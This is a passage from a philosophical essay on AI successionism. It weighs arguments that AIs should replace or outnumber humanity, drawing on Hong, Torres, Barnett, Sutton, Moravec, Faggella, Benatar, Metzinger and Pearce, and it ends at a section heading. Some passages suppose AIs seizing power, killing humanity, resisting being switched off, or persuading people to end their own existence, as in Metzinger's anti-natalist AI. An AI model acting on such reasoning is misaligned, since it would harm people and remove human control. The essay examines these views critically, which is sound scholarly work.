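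Giving priority to the worse off does not help. On that view, known as prioritarianism, a gain counts for less when it goes to someone who is already well off. But ten new lives that are far better than the one they replace still add more value. Hong therefore applies the idea to groups. He takes the total well-being of humans and of AIs separately, applies to each a function g that rises more and more slowly, and adds the results:

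value = g(human well-being) + g(AI well-being).

When AIs already have an enormous amount, giving them a little more adds less than giving humans a little more. If g is the square root and AIs are a thousand times as efficient as humans, the best division gives humans about 0.1 per cent of all resources. If AIs are ten thousand times as efficient, humans get about 0.01 per cent, which matches a rough proposal by Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. If g is the logarithm, the division is close to half and half.

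Hong's method does not protect humans for every choice of g. Suppose that AIs have everything and that their well-being is W. Moving a little to humans improves matters only if

g′(0) > 1000 × g′(W),

where g′ is the rate at which g rises. In other words, the first human well-being must count for more than a thousand times as much, unit for unit, as the last AI well-being. The square root passes this test because it rises infinitely steeply at zero. A function that curves only slightly would fail it, and humans would get nothing.

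The result also depends on how we sort beings into groups. If everyone belongs to one group, Hong's view becomes ordinary total utilitarianism, on which the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. It becomes ordinary prioritarianism if everyone is a separate group, and in both cases humans lose their protection. Hong suggests separating groups by features that explain large differences in well-being. That would separate humans from super-beneficiaries, but it might also separate many kinds of AI from one another, and every extra group would reduce humanity's share.

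Hong also holds that we cannot rank two populations that contain different groups, so his theory cannot recommend creating super-beneficiaries. But it also means that adding a galaxy of happy AIs to a world of unharmed humans would not be an improvement, which successionists will find hard to believe. Hong admits another awkward result, that creating a new group by oppressing some people would not make the world worse in his ranking.

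Shiller would probably reply that dividing the population by species builds in the bias he wants people to set aside. He could also point out that the two of them hardly disagree in practice, at least on the square-root version. If AIs stay on Earth, a thousandth of all resources is close to his token communities. But if they spread through the affectable universe, a thousandth would be about two billion billion stars, far more than a reserve in the solar system.

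### How much would people now alive lose?

For Hong, the harm of replacement lies in the world that results. Others think extinction is bad only because of what it does to people while it happens. In a 2025 article, Torres distinguishes the process of Going Extinct from the subsequent state of Being Extinct, and sorts views about extinction into three kinds.

On equivalence views, extinction is bad only insofar as the process makes people suffer or die early. On further-loss views, the absence of humans is also bad, for instance because it prevents future happiness or leaves science unfinished. On pro-extinctionist views, the absence of humans is better than their continued existence, though most people who hold these views would still condemn killing everyone.

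Equivalence and further-loss theorists would judge Shiller's proposal differently. If everyone freely chose to have artificial children and the last humans lived well, an equivalence theorist would not object. Torres, a determined opponent of AI succession, broadly accepts an equivalence view and so might not object to this peaceful version. Further-loss theorists would have to say exactly what disappears. AIs could finish the science and might supply the happiness, but they could not supply human friendships or family celebrations. Shiller is an unusual pro-extinctionist because his case rests on how good the AIs' lives would be, not on any benefit from an empty Earth.

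Torres notes that a promise to prevent human extinction can mean less than it seems to. Some philosophers define "humanity" as any intelligent life that originated on Earth, or extend it to non-biological descendants with a moral status like ours. Under such a definition, someone could say that humanity had survived even if *Homo sapiens* had disappeared.

Vilaça (2026), in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, criticises Torres for announcing a consensus without reviewing enough of the literature and for not explaining why these three positions are the main ones. These are fair criticisms of how well Torres supports the classification, but they do not undermine the distinction between the process and the state. Vilaça also accepts that the overview may be useful as an introduction.

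The process may not be as painless as Shiller hopes. Torres argues that people might despair if they knew that humanity was ending, in a way they would not during an ordinary catastrophe. Scheffler's thought experiments suggest that many of their projects would also lose their point. Shiller replies that the last generation need not feel lonely or hopeless, since they would have one another and their artificial children for company. This might comfort someone who had chosen to raise such a child, but not someone who had wanted human grandchildren. Shiller's principle applies only if the harm to people now alive is comparatively small, so deep and widespread grief would count against total replacement on his own terms. Near-total replacement would cause less grief, since those who cared most about having human descendants could have them.

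A violent takeover would fail Shiller's condition. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), Matthew Barnett says that AI-caused extinction would be bad mainly because everyone alive would die. He adds that this would not be far worse than what people already face, since ageing will kill billions over the coming decades. He also objects to putting the species ahead of its members. Someone who did so might delay a cure for ageing by a century to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point, even if billions of people died as a result. Barnett's point is a reason to develop AI that can help people now alive, but not a reason for humanity to end afterwards. People cured of ageing could live for a very long time in a reserve, and either kind of replacement would be compatible with their survival only if it killed no one.

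### Successors with no experiences

The successors discussed so far were assumed to be conscious. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) propose that if humanity were dying out anyway, perhaps because of climate change or an incurable virus, it should build humanoid robots to carry on some of what is valuable about humans. A robot might learn a particular person's memories, habits and character, as the robot Klara is meant to do for a sick girl in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. Torres criticised the paper as a form of "digital eugenics". Vilaça replies that he and Lavazza never recommend replacing humanity, and he is right that they offer the robots as a fallback for when humans are about to disappear.

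Lavazza and Vilaça expect such robots would probably not be conscious in the way humans are, but they think the robots would still preserve part of what is valuable, because they could behave morally and keep human culture going. The robots might even restart life from chemicals and guide its evolution towards beings like humans.

Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, doubts that a world without experiences would be worth much. He thinks few people would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, even if they wrote novels or mastered the piano in that time, especially if nobody would ever consciously enjoy the results. He also imagines a world of systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, that make endless progress in science and art with nobody there to notice. Erler allows that knowledge and achievement may be good for a being that feels nothing, as some philosophers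 believe, but questions how much they would be worth on their own. The most convincing benefit that Lavazza and Vilaça mention, restarting life, supports his point, because it matters mainly if the new life eventually has experiences.

Shiller calls it reasonable to doubt that we could ever know whether artificial minds were conscious. But doubt alone does not defeat his argument. If conscious AIs would produce a thousand times as much well-being as humans from the same resources, then replacing a human with AIs increases expected well-being whenever the probability that they are conscious is greater than one in a thousand.

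However, expected well-being leaves out how bad it would be to lose everything. Under total replacement, there is a probability of 1 − p that the AIs feel nothing, which would leave the universe with no experiences except those of any surviving animals or alien life. A reserve on Earth would preserve human experience for as long as it survived, and would use less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Anyone even slightly averse to an empty universe therefore has a reason to keep one. The people in the reserve might also discover that the AIs felt nothing, but they could correct the mistake only if they had some power over what happened elsewhere.

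### Which AIs would be worth making way for?

Consciousness is not enough to make an AI a good successor, because a conscious AI might still want something worthless. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked when an unaligned AI, one that does not try to do what its makers want, would still be morally valuable. He imagined simulating the Earth until evolution produced an intelligent civilisation, then giving that civilisation control of the real world, perhaps after testing how it would treat others in a similar position. Christiano called this strategy implausible, but it shows that he did not think a good successor had to obey humans.

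Christiano was much less hopeful about AIs in general. In a passage that Barnett quotes, he says that people who welcome whatever AI descendants choose to do are thinking of AIs as children. He argues that it would be just as accurate to think of them as companies, and to imagine an "automated PepsiCo" spreading through the universe in pursuit of its own version of profit.

Barnett replies that an AI with strange goals could still be conscious and enjoy achieving them. Humans get satisfaction from buying luxury watches, which seems no more worthwhile than making paperclips. He thinks consciousness probably arose separately in humans and octopuses, so it may not be rare in complex minds. He also expects AIs trained largely on human data to acquire human concepts of what is valuable. He therefore finds it unclear whether unaligned AIs would be worse than aligned ones from a total utilitarian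 perspective. Most humans are not utilitarians either, and might not use their resources to create as many happy beings as possible.

This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that unaligned AIs would be worthless. It gives much less support to replacing humans, because Shiller's argument requires creatures whose lives are far better than ours, and satisfaction as a by-product of making paperclips might fall well short of that. Christiano made a related point in the discussion of his essay, that an AI that does not care about valuable experiences is unlikely to create many of them by accident. Barnett's expectation about training also weakens Shiller's second assumption. An AI that learns human ideas of value from human data might learn human vices too, so designers could not simply leave them out.

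There is also a reason to build an aligned AI first even if good successors are possible. People who kept control could still decide to create successors after more thought, whereas they might never regain control after handing it to the wrong AI.

### When would total replacement be better?

For total replacement to be better than near-total replacement, all of the following would have to be true:

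1. The AIs have experiences, and their lives are so much better than human lives that using the last human resources for them is worth the risk of being wrong.
2. AIs would actually use what humans give up to create such lives, and could not create them just as well without those resources.
3. Extra well-being for AIs keeps enough of its value, however much they already have, to outweigh the loss of the last humans.
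4. Nothing else about humanity's continued existence is valuable enough to justify the cost of a small reserve.
5. The last humans can disappear without suffering or coercion that outweighs the gain.

The case for near-total replacement requires much weaker assumptions. Someone can value humanity a little for its own sake, or worry a little that AI successors would be unconscious, and still want AIs to have nearly everything. If humans and AIs had only the Earth to share, such a person might accept keeping only a few million humans. But if AIs could use the rest of the Sun's light, the same person could leave the whole Earth to humans, and AIs would give up less than a billionth of the Sun's light.

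A strict total utilitarian who is confident about the AIs would still prefer that no humans remain, because the Earth could always hold more well-being without them. Shiller, however, is willing to keep a token human population for the sake of diversity.

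## Can the argument from evolution be satisfied while humans remain?

The argument from evolution depends on where life seems to be heading, whereas Shiller's case for replacement depends on how good artificial lives would be. Hans Moravec, Richard Sutton and Dan Faggella all see machines as life's next step, but they don't all admire the same thing about evolution. Someone might value the endless growth of new forms, the greater minds it produces, or simply the victory of whatever is fittest. Humans could remain in a future with new forms and greater minds, but it is harder to see how they could if the fittest must always win.

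### Moravec's mind children

Moravec's argument in *Mind Children* is about inheritance. For most of the history of life, each generation passed on nearly everything through its genes. Humans added culture, a second inheritance that includes language, tools and science. It grows far faster than the genetic one, but it still needs human bodies and brains to carry it. Moravec expects machines to take over this role once they can maintain and improve themselves without help, at which point human genes would no longer be essential.

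Moravec compares this to the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's theory about the origin of life, with humans in the role of clay. Cairns-Smith proposed that the first things on Earth to evolve were tiny clay crystals, which copied the pattern of their own flaws as they grew. Some crystals did better with the help of carbon-based molecules. The molecules eventually became better at copying themselves than the clay was, and life went on without the clay.

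Nobody has shown that life began this way. Even if it did, clay only stopped carrying the inheritance, and it is still one of the most common materials on Earth. Humans could likewise stop being the main carriers of knowledge and live on, and Moravec later pictured them in comfortable retirement on Earth. But he doesn't treat their survival as important. In *Mind Children* he expects humanity to fade away like an aged parent, and thinks little would be lost because the machines could remember almost everything about us. If the inheritance is what matters, he is right that it could survive without people, but it could survive just as well if they remained.

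### Sutton's four steps

In his 2023 talk, Sutton urged people to prepare for succession instead of resisting it. He gives his reasoning step by step in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025):

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to reach superintelligence.
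4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession is inevitable, either to AIs or to humans whom AI has augmented. Patel accepts all four steps.

The first step is weaker than it looks, because people can agree to restrict a technology without sharing a view of how to run the world. Governments that disagreed about much else agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Superintelligence would be harder to give up, because it could give great power to whoever builds it, so Sutton may be right about what will happen. But the outcome depends on what governments do, and he treats it as settled.

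The fourth step, that more intelligent beings gain power over time, is doubtful as a rule about people, since the cleverest people rarely run countries. It is more plausible when the gap in intelligence is as wide as the one between humans and chimpanzees. Even then, beings that gain power need not take all of it, and what they take depends on what they want.

The conclusion also covers futures in which augmented humans end up in charge, which many people would describe as humanity keeping control. If AIs ended up in charge, the four steps would establish succession in control, but none of them implies that humans disappear.

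### Why welcome the inevitable?

Inevitability is no reason to be glad of something, and Sutton doesn't claim it is. He says succession could turn out well or badly, and gives separate reasons for thinking positively about it.

One reason Sutton gives for building intelligence is that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, so success would be a triumph for science and the humanities. He admits that this reason is human-centred. He then takes what he calls the point of view of the universe and describes four great stages, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. Plants, animals and humans are replicators, which can make copies of themselves without understanding how they work. People can have intelligent children, for example, without knowing what intelligence is. Sutton thinks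 people do understand how designed intelligence works, and can therefore change it in new ways and at new speeds.

Each new stage in this history adds to the earlier ones. Dust remained after stars formed, and stars remained after life began. Life still depends on a star. If the age of design follows the same pattern, it will add designed minds to a universe that still contains replicators.

The contrast between replication and design is also less sharp than Sutton suggests. Engineers design the procedure that trains an AI, but as Patel points out, they don't fully understand the system that results. Digital minds would also be very good replicators, since anyone with enough hardware can copy a file. In the same interview, Sutton imagines AIs that send out copies of themselves to learn new things and then try to absorb what the copies have learned. He warns that the returning information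 could contain viruses or hidden goals that take over the original mind. Such a world would have plenty of replication and plenty of competition between replicators.

Sutton's remaining reasons are about attitude. He thinks we can choose whether to regard AIs as offspring and celebrate what they achieve, or to be horrified that they are not us. He also thinks the present world is "pretty bad", so he is open to change. Patel replies that kinship is little reason to welcome a successor, since the Nazis were human and nobody would want to hand power to a future generation of Nazis. He adds that a Russian who was unhappy under the tsar still had good reason to ask what kind of revolution was on offer. Sutton agrees that people should try to make the future good, but warns them against feeling entitled to it because they were here first. He asks how much control one species on one planet should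 have.

This is a good objection to giving humans the final say over the whole future, at level 4, but a poor one to a reserve. Sutton recommends that people pursue local goals, such as their own lives and families, and calls it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future evolve in the way one wants. People who govern their own planet and leave the other stars to AIs would be following this advice, while AIs that insisted on having that planet as well would not.

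Sutton goes further near the end of the interview and says of any change that "we want it to be voluntary rather than imposed on people". If he means this strictly, humans who do not want to be replaced should be free to carry on.

Sutton sounds less protective of humans in a newspaper essay from October 2025. According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, the essay's writer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, and Sutton answered that there was nothing "sacred about human DNA". He also compared AIs to children and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Both answers are compatible with his remark about voluntary change, because people can have a right not to be killed even if their DNA is nothing special, and a parent who would never want such a button would still object to being killed by the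 child.

### Does evolution point anywhere?

Each of these arguments infers what people should do from a description of how life has developed. David Hume argued that no description of the world implies a duty unless we add a premise about what is good. Natural selection produced both parental love and parasites that eat their hosts alive, so anyone who approves of only one of these is using a standard that does not come from evolution.

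T. H. Huxley, a leading defender of Darwin, said much the same in *Evolution and Ethics* (1893). He thought a society makes moral progress by resisting the struggle for existence, for instance by caring for people who would otherwise not survive.

The claim that evolution has a direction is also questionable. In *Full House* (1996), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that life spread towards greater complexity largely because it began near the minimum and could not become much simpler. Most organisms are still bacteria. Many lineages have also become simpler, such as tapeworms, which have lost their guts, and cave fish, which have lost their eyes. A successionist can fairly reply that the most intelligent creatures have become more intelligent over time, even if most life has not. But this describes one lineage, and the others did not have to die out for it to develop.

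Another argument for succession appeals to consistency. In *Why I am not a successionist*, which defends loyalty to one's own kind, Nina Panickssery reports that some people have told her that if she is glad chimpanzees evolved into humans, she should welcome a much faster version of the same process. This does show that she can't object to every change in what her descendants are like. However, humans did not evolve from chimpanzees. The two species share an ancestor and both still exist, so someone can consistently be glad that humans exist without wishing that chimpanzees didn't.

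### Intelligence and the flow of energy

Some accelerationists hope to find the missing direction in physics. They usually start from the fact that living things stay organised by taking in concentrated energy, such as sunlight or food, and giving it off as heat. This increases entropy, roughly a measure of how spread out energy is. The physicist Jeremy England has proposed that, under some conditions, matter with an outside supply of energy tends to become arranged in ways that absorb and give off more of it. Guillaume Verdon and other founders of e/acc extend the idea to civilisations. Because smarter civilisations find and use more energy, these founders think the universe favours intelligence and that people should help it along, whether it runs on brains or chips.

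England's proposal is about what matter tends to do, so Hume's objection applies here too. And if spreading energy out were really the goal, intelligence would be an odd way to pursue it. The Earth absorbs sunlight from a surface at about 5,800 K and radiates the same power, P, back into space at an average of about 255 K. Leaving out some details of how radiation carries entropy, the rate at which this produces entropy is proportional to

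P × (1/255 − 1/5,800).

The Earth reflects about 30 per cent of the sunlight it receives. If someone painted the whole planet black, it would absorb all of that light and warm to about 279 K. P would rise by about 43 per cent, while the difference in brackets would fall by about 9 per cent. The planet would produce about 30 per cent more entropy than it does now, even if the paint killed everything on it.

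Verdon evidently doesn't want this. *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a newsletter version of Sigal Samuel's report on the successionists, says his company aims to build the world's most efficient computers. A more efficient computer gives off less heat for the same calculation. Verdon could reply that cheaper computing would lead people to do far more of it, so total energy use would rise. But then he would value the computing, with the heat only a by-product.

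The thermodynamic argument also gives AIs almost no reason to take the Earth from humans. The sunlight that lands on farms and forests turns into waste heat anyway. Even if only the energy that intelligent beings use counts, a reserve for humans on Earth would deprive AIs of less than a billionth of the Sun's output.

### Complexity as a goal

Complexity may seem a better candidate than heat, because brains and cities are more complex than rocks. Centauri Dreams' *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021) holds that human and technological networks become better, on average, as they become more complex. It also describes life after biology as inevitable on every Earthlike planet.

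The 2026 essay with the forest parable objects that such measures give absurd results when maximized. One standard measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string. A very short program can print a million zeros, while a program that prints a million random digits has to be about as long as the digits themselves. A great novel contains patterns that allow a shorter program to produce it, so it scores lower than random text of the same length. Maximizing Kolmogorov complexity would therefore mean replacing the books in every library with random text.

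Entropy is no better, since it is greatest when everything has dispersed into a uniform cloud of gas. Its opposite, negentropy, is greatest in a universe frozen at absolute zero, where nothing moves.

A successionist could look for a more sophisticated measure. The physicist Charles Bennett defined the "logical depth" of an object as, roughly, how long the shortest program that produces it takes to run. A string of zeros and a string of random digits are both shallow, because a short program prints the zeros quickly and the program for the random string just lists its digits. Things produced by a long history, such as organisms, are deep. But the result of an enormous, pointless calculation is also deep, and nobody would give up humanity for that.

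The objection works against the view that complexity is what makes things good. It is weaker against Centauri Dreams, which says only that goodness has risen with complexity so far. That could be true even if the most complex arrangement isn't the best, since complexity might improve a society only up to a point. But this claim can't justify replacing humans, because it doesn't imply that something more complex than humanity would always be better.

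### Faggella's worthy successor

Faggella asks for more than complexity. According to a 2025 WIRED report, which the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, he thinks the "moral aim" of advanced AI is to create an intelligence so powerful and wise that people "would gladly prefer that it (not humanity) determine the future path of life".

Faggella's theory of value uses the word "potentia", taken from the philosopher Spinoza, for all the powers that help living things persist, from a bacterium's ability to digest sugar to human language and science. He thinks that humans have only a small part of the possible potentia, and that most kinds of value are still undiscovered. Shapiro finds this mystical and takes potentia to mean "the spark of life".

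For Faggella, a worthy successor must be conscious and capable of autopoiesis, or self-creation, by which he means that it keeps evolving and opening up new powers and experiences. This rules out AIs that make endless scientific progress but feel nothing, as well as contented AIs that never change. Faggella told WIRED that he was not advocating the destruction of humanity and, if anything, wanted AI progress to slow down so that it could go in the right direction. Panickssery agrees with him that a worthy successor would be worth trying to build if human extinction were nearly inevitable, but they disagree about whether to prefer one when humanity could survive.

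The essay with the forest parable suggests that Faggella invented a word for the ultimate value, potentia, because every existing word has some foolish implication. In reply, one reader interpreted potentia as life becoming richer in a way that respects the individuality of humans, rather than as a quantity to maximize. The reader compared it to research on open-endedness, which studies systems that keep producing new things. The reader added that Faggella questions whether humans need to be in charge but doesn't presuppose that AIs should take their place.

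The reply rescues potentia from the objection, but if nobody can measure potentia, nobody can show that AIs would add more of it by taking the last of humanity's land. The reader's interpretation is also more favourable to humans than Faggella's criteria, neither of which mentions humans, and the reader admits that he cannot speak for Faggella. Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, says its Worthy Successor series is about posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". That description comes much closer to presupposing that humans should hand over control.

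### Process, product or victory

What these writers value in evolution determines whether they could accept a future with humans in it.

| What makes evolution good | Is there room for humans? | Is there a reason to keep them? |
|---|---|---|
| **Process:** life keeps growing and producing new forms | Yes, if they don't hold back growth elsewhere | Yes, because they add variety |
| **Product:** greater minds come to exist | Yes, once greater minds exist | No |
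| **Fitness:** the fittest prevail | Only if they can hold their place without protection | No |

Faggella's demand for autopoiesis and Moravec's growing inheritance both fit the process view. Someone who holds this view wants the universe to keep producing new kinds of life and thought, and humans living in their own way would be one of those kinds. Human societies that choose their own course could develop in ways AIs would never have tried, even if AIs could imitate human societies. A reserve would occupy a tiny part of the universe and might add to the universe's variety.

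The history of life gives this view mixed support. Bacteria still flourish beside animals, and mosses beside flowering plants. But most species that have ever lived are extinct, and newcomers often eliminate rivals that need the same food or space. The Neanderthals, whom Sutton mentions in his interview, disappeared after *Homo sapiens* spread into their territory. Chimpanzees survive, but they are endangered, largely because humans hunt them and cut down their forests. Older forms tend to last when newer ones don't need the same resources. Centauri Dreams expects machines to be more "resource-independent" than biological life, which would make it easier for them to leave humans alone. But if they wanted the Earth anyway, only an agreement or their own restraint would protect people.

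Level 4 is much harder to reconcile with the process view. If humans could veto any new kind of mind anywhere, they might stop the growth that makes evolution valuable. They might use the veto only to prevent disasters, and then little growth would be lost, but a supporter of open-ended growth would have to trust every future generation of humans to be that restrained.

On the product view, greater minds are what matter, and the process is good because it leads to them. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* describes a future of this kind. AIs and humans live together peacefully for a while, and some merge into cyborgs. The AIs and cyborgs then settle the galaxy, where they make art and do philosophy that humans could not understand. Most humans either stay on Earth or die out, perhaps because they prefer sex robots to real relationships.

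Greater minds come to occupy the galaxy in both versions of the scenario. The product view therefore doesn't require humans to disappear, but it gives no reason to prefer either version. Someone who thinks greatness grows with size might want the Earth's matter and energy too, but these would make almost no difference to a civilisation that already had the galaxy.

The fitness view, by contrast, treats winning itself as the mark of value. Nick Land's picture of capitalism producing a superintelligence and discarding humanity comes close to this view. Sutton does too when he asks, in Slashdot's summary, why AIs that are smarter than people shouldn't also be more powerful if they can be. If the contest decides what deserves to exist, a treaty that protects humans interferes with it, however small the protected region.

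However, biologists define fitness as survival and reproduction in an environment, not as strength, and an organism's environment includes other creatures. Wheat and dogs have spread around the world because humans like having them. If AIs choose to protect humans, and humans flourish as a result, then humans are fit in that environment. A defender of the fitness view could count only survival without protection, but would need a reason from outside biology, since nature contains no such distinction. If the defender instead holds that whatever survives is good, the view can't guide anyone's choices, because the outcome would count as good whether humans live or die.

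Fitness is also a poor guide to what is worth having. Chickens outnumber people and are a great success by the standards of natural selection, yet many spend their short lives in crowded sheds. AIs could likewise spread through the universe by copying themselves faster than their rivals, yet feel nothing or be miserable. Faggella's criteria would exclude such AIs, so he can't consistently hold the fitness view.

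### Would a lasting reserve satisfy Faggella?

Faggella told the New York symposium that trying to preserve the human species as it is would be silly. He contrasted "cosmic" questions with questions that would tie all our moral aspirations "eternally to 23 chromosomes". He also mocks the hope of keeping humans, or anything like them, in charge by calling it an "Eternal Hominid Kingdom".

These remarks are mostly about humans ruling everything forever, and about people who can't imagine value in anything unlike themselves. A reserve for humans in the solar system involves neither. Conscious, ever-developing AIs could have the rest of the galaxy, and humans could stay as they are without limiting anyone else's aspirations to what human biology allows. By Faggella's two criteria, this future would contain nearly everything he wants.

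Faggella would probably still resist a guarantee that the reserve would last for ever. A worthy successor is supposed to determine the future path of life, including human life, and it would not fully control that path if humans could hold it to a permanent promise. But humans would not really govern their territory if the successor could cancel the reserve whenever it found a better use for the Earth. Faggella could therefore accept a reserve that a worthy successor chose to maintain, which might give humans level 2 for as long as the successor wished. He would have to give up a small part of his ideal to let them have level 3 as a right.

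## Can the aim of reducing suffering be met without ending humanity?

A reserve for humans would take up so little of the universe that most people who want happier minds or endless evolution could overlook it, but that is harder for someone who wants less suffering, because people in the reserve would still fall ill, grieve and hurt one another. If preventing suffering comes before everything else, it is hard to see why the people in the reserve should go on having children. But the same reasoning applies to the AIs outside it, and there could be vastly more of them.

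### Smart's world-exploder

Negative utilitarianism is the view that we should minimise suffering, and that happiness doesn't count in its own right. The philosopher Karl Popper suggested that ethics becomes clearer if it demands the elimination of suffering rather than the promotion of happiness. R. N. Smart (1958) replied in *Negative Utilitarianism* with the example of a ruler who has a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before they died, so using the weapon would reduce suffering. A negative utilitarian ruler would therefore have a duty to use it, but Smart thought that doing so would be plainly wicked.

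Popper also had principles against tyranny and intolerance, and this "benevolent world-exploder" seems to violate both. Smart answered that even kindly tyranny is wrong because it leads to misery in the long run, and that no such misery could follow the end of the world.

Smart meant the example as a refutation, but it becomes the simplest suffering-based argument for succession if we replace the weapon with AIs that painlessly kill everyone and feel nothing themselves.

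In *The World Destruction Argument*, the philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017) replies that ordinary utilitarianism, which adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, faces an objection at least as serious. Suppose someone could kill every being on Earth that can have good or bad experiences and replace them all with machines whose total well-being would be slightly greater. Ordinary utilitarianism implies that this would be right. Knutsson finds this harder to accept than Smart's case. People often excuse killing that prevents something terrible, as when a police officer shoots someone about to commit murder, but hardly anyone would excuse killing to make room for happier beings.

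Knutsson's reply shows that the difficulty arises for any view on which only the total matters and any means are allowed, not just for views focused on suffering. It doesn't make the world-exploder any more acceptable. A suffering-focused person can accept a rule against killing as readily as anyone else, but that rule still leaves a peaceful version of the argument, in which people stop having children. To avoid a duty to end all sentient life, Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, changes the theory of value instead of adding a rule against killing, basing value on needs rather than on pleasure and pain.

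### Benatar's asymmetry

The philosopher David Benatar is the best-known defender of antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to have children. His main argument, which Benatar restates in *Every Conceivable Harm* (2012), compares existing with never existing and rests on four claims:

1. It is bad when someone feels pain.
2. It is good when someone feels pleasure.
3. It is good when there is no pain, even if no one exists to benefit.
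4. It is not bad when there is no pleasure, unless somebody misses out on it.

Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm, however much pleasure the life contains. He reasons that never existing has the advantage of avoiding pain, and that the lack of pleasure is no disadvantage, because someone who never exists doesn't miss it.

Benatar supports the asymmetry by pointing to common judgments it would explain. Most people think we have a duty not to create a child who would be miserable, but no duty to create one who would be happy. We are sad about distant people who suffer, yet we don't mourn the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island.

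The philosopher Thaddeus Metz objects that even if the four claims are true, we can't tell whether a life is a harm until we know how much pleasure and pain it contains. Benatar answers that the amounts are irrelevant if existence has no advantage. His answer depends on taking the fourth claim to mean that the absence of pleasure is no worse than its presence would have been, and anyone who thinks a happy life is worth creating will deny this.

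Benatar wants humanity to die out, but Crooked Timber's *Better Never to Have Been* (2008) explains that he allows only morally permissible means. People may decide not to have children, but nobody may commit murder or force a woman to have an abortion. People who reject his argument could therefore keep humanity going. By the same argument, an AI that would ever feel pain would be harmed by coming into existence, so Benatar's reasoning supports AI succession only if the AIs feel nothing.

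### Metzinger's benevolent AI

In Smart's example, a human ruler decides that humanity should end. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, imagines an AI that comes to a similar conclusion out of kindness. It is superintelligent, fully respects human interests, and is better than any human at moral reasoning. It then reasons as follows:

1. Biological creatures hardly ever achieve even a neutral balance of good and bad experiences, although evolution has made them unable to notice.
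2. Suffering is not simply the reverse of happiness, because it involves a much stronger urge for change. People dimly recognise this when they feel that helping someone in pain is more urgent than making a contented person happier.
3. Minimising suffering is therefore an even higher human value than maximising happiness.
4. Nobody can suffer from not existing.

The AI concludes that it would be best for future self-conscious beings on Earth never to exist. It kills no one, but tries to persuade humans to end their own existence peacefully. Metzinger wants to show that a wish for humanity to end could come from moral insight, without any fault in the AI's goals. He is not predicting that this will happen. The scenario should worry people who favour a handoff to an AI once they are satisfied that it is benevolent, because this AI would meet that condition.

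Metzinger admits the first step might be false. This would be hard to check, because he attributes people's attachment to life to an "existence bias" that makes them want to go on living even when it isn't in their interest. Someone who says life is good might be right or might be showing the bias.

He also describes an alternative, "Scenario 2", in which the AI helps people change their brains so that their lives become good on balance. He cautions that wild animals would go on suffering even if every human became a "vegan Buddha". But they would go on suffering without humans too, so their suffering is no reason to prefer human extinction.

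### Does human cruelty justify replacement?

In *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007), the philosopher Eric Dietrich is more concerned with the suffering humans cause than with the suffering they endure. He argues that humans are causing a mass extinction of other species and that much of their cruelty to one another is innate. He cites research suggesting that having a stepfather is the best predictor of whether a child will be abused or killed, and compares this with langur monkeys, whose males kill the previous male's infants when they take over a troop. He gives a similar evolutionary explanation for rape, which is highly controversial. Dietrich thinks education won't remove such behaviour if it is a product of evolution. He would rather build machines that have humanity's art, science and moral ideals but not its cruelty, after which he thinks humans should "exit, stage left".

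An evolved tendency may still be controllable. Most stepfathers never hurt a child, and murder rates differ enormously between countries and have changed over the centuries far faster than human genes could.

Dietrich's method also suggests an alternative to extinction. He expects scientists to discover the algorithms that govern the human mind and then to build machines without some of those that make people behave abominably. If scientists understood cruelty that well, they might be able to treat it in humans. Shiller would say that it is easier to start afresh, but that is a weak reason for a species to disappear. The machines could instead protect people from one another without replacing them.

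### Pearce's programme

The philosopher David Pearce shares the aim of ending suffering but wants to keep the creatures that suffer. According to Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering*, he hopes to use genetic engineering and other technology to "eradicate suffering in all sentient life". *The Hedonistic Imperative* (Pearce, 1995) defends this programme partly on negative-utilitarian grounds.

*The Abolitionist Project*, Pearce's outline on HedWeb, explains why better living conditions would not be enough. Sadness, jealousy and anxiety exist because they helped our ancestors pass on their genes, so people would still feel them even in comfort. Pearce considers three remedies. He thinks society is least likely to adopt wireheading, which means stimulating the brain's reward system directly, more likely to adopt designer drugs, and most likely to adopt genetic engineering.

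Pearce wants feelings to keep rising and falling with events, but on a scale that runs from good to wonderful. EA Forum's *David Pearce* quotes his phrase for this, "information-sensitive gradients of intelligent bliss". Someone who touched a hot stove would feel less good and pull their hand away.

Nobody has shown that this is possible for a whole population, and it would take at least the following:

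- **A substitute for pain.** People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves without noticing, so whatever replaced pain would have to warn them as reliably and motivate them as strongly.
- **Treatment for people already alive.** Changing the genes of embryos would do nothing for them, so they would need drugs or gene therapy.
- **Changes to animals.** Humans could stop farming animals, but relieving wild animals would mean altering or managing countless species without ruining the ecosystems they live in.
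- **Very wide consent.** Parents who refused would have children who suffered in the ordinary human way.

An advanced AI might do much of the scientific work, as in Metzinger's Scenario 2, but it couldn't remove the conflict over consent. Some suffering will continue indefinitely if people are allowed to refuse the changes, but if they are forced to accept them, humans do not really govern themselves and level 3 is lost. Panickssery might accept descendants changed in this way if each generation endorsed the next step, but she could hardly accept an AI that imposed the changes.

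### Strict and weighted views

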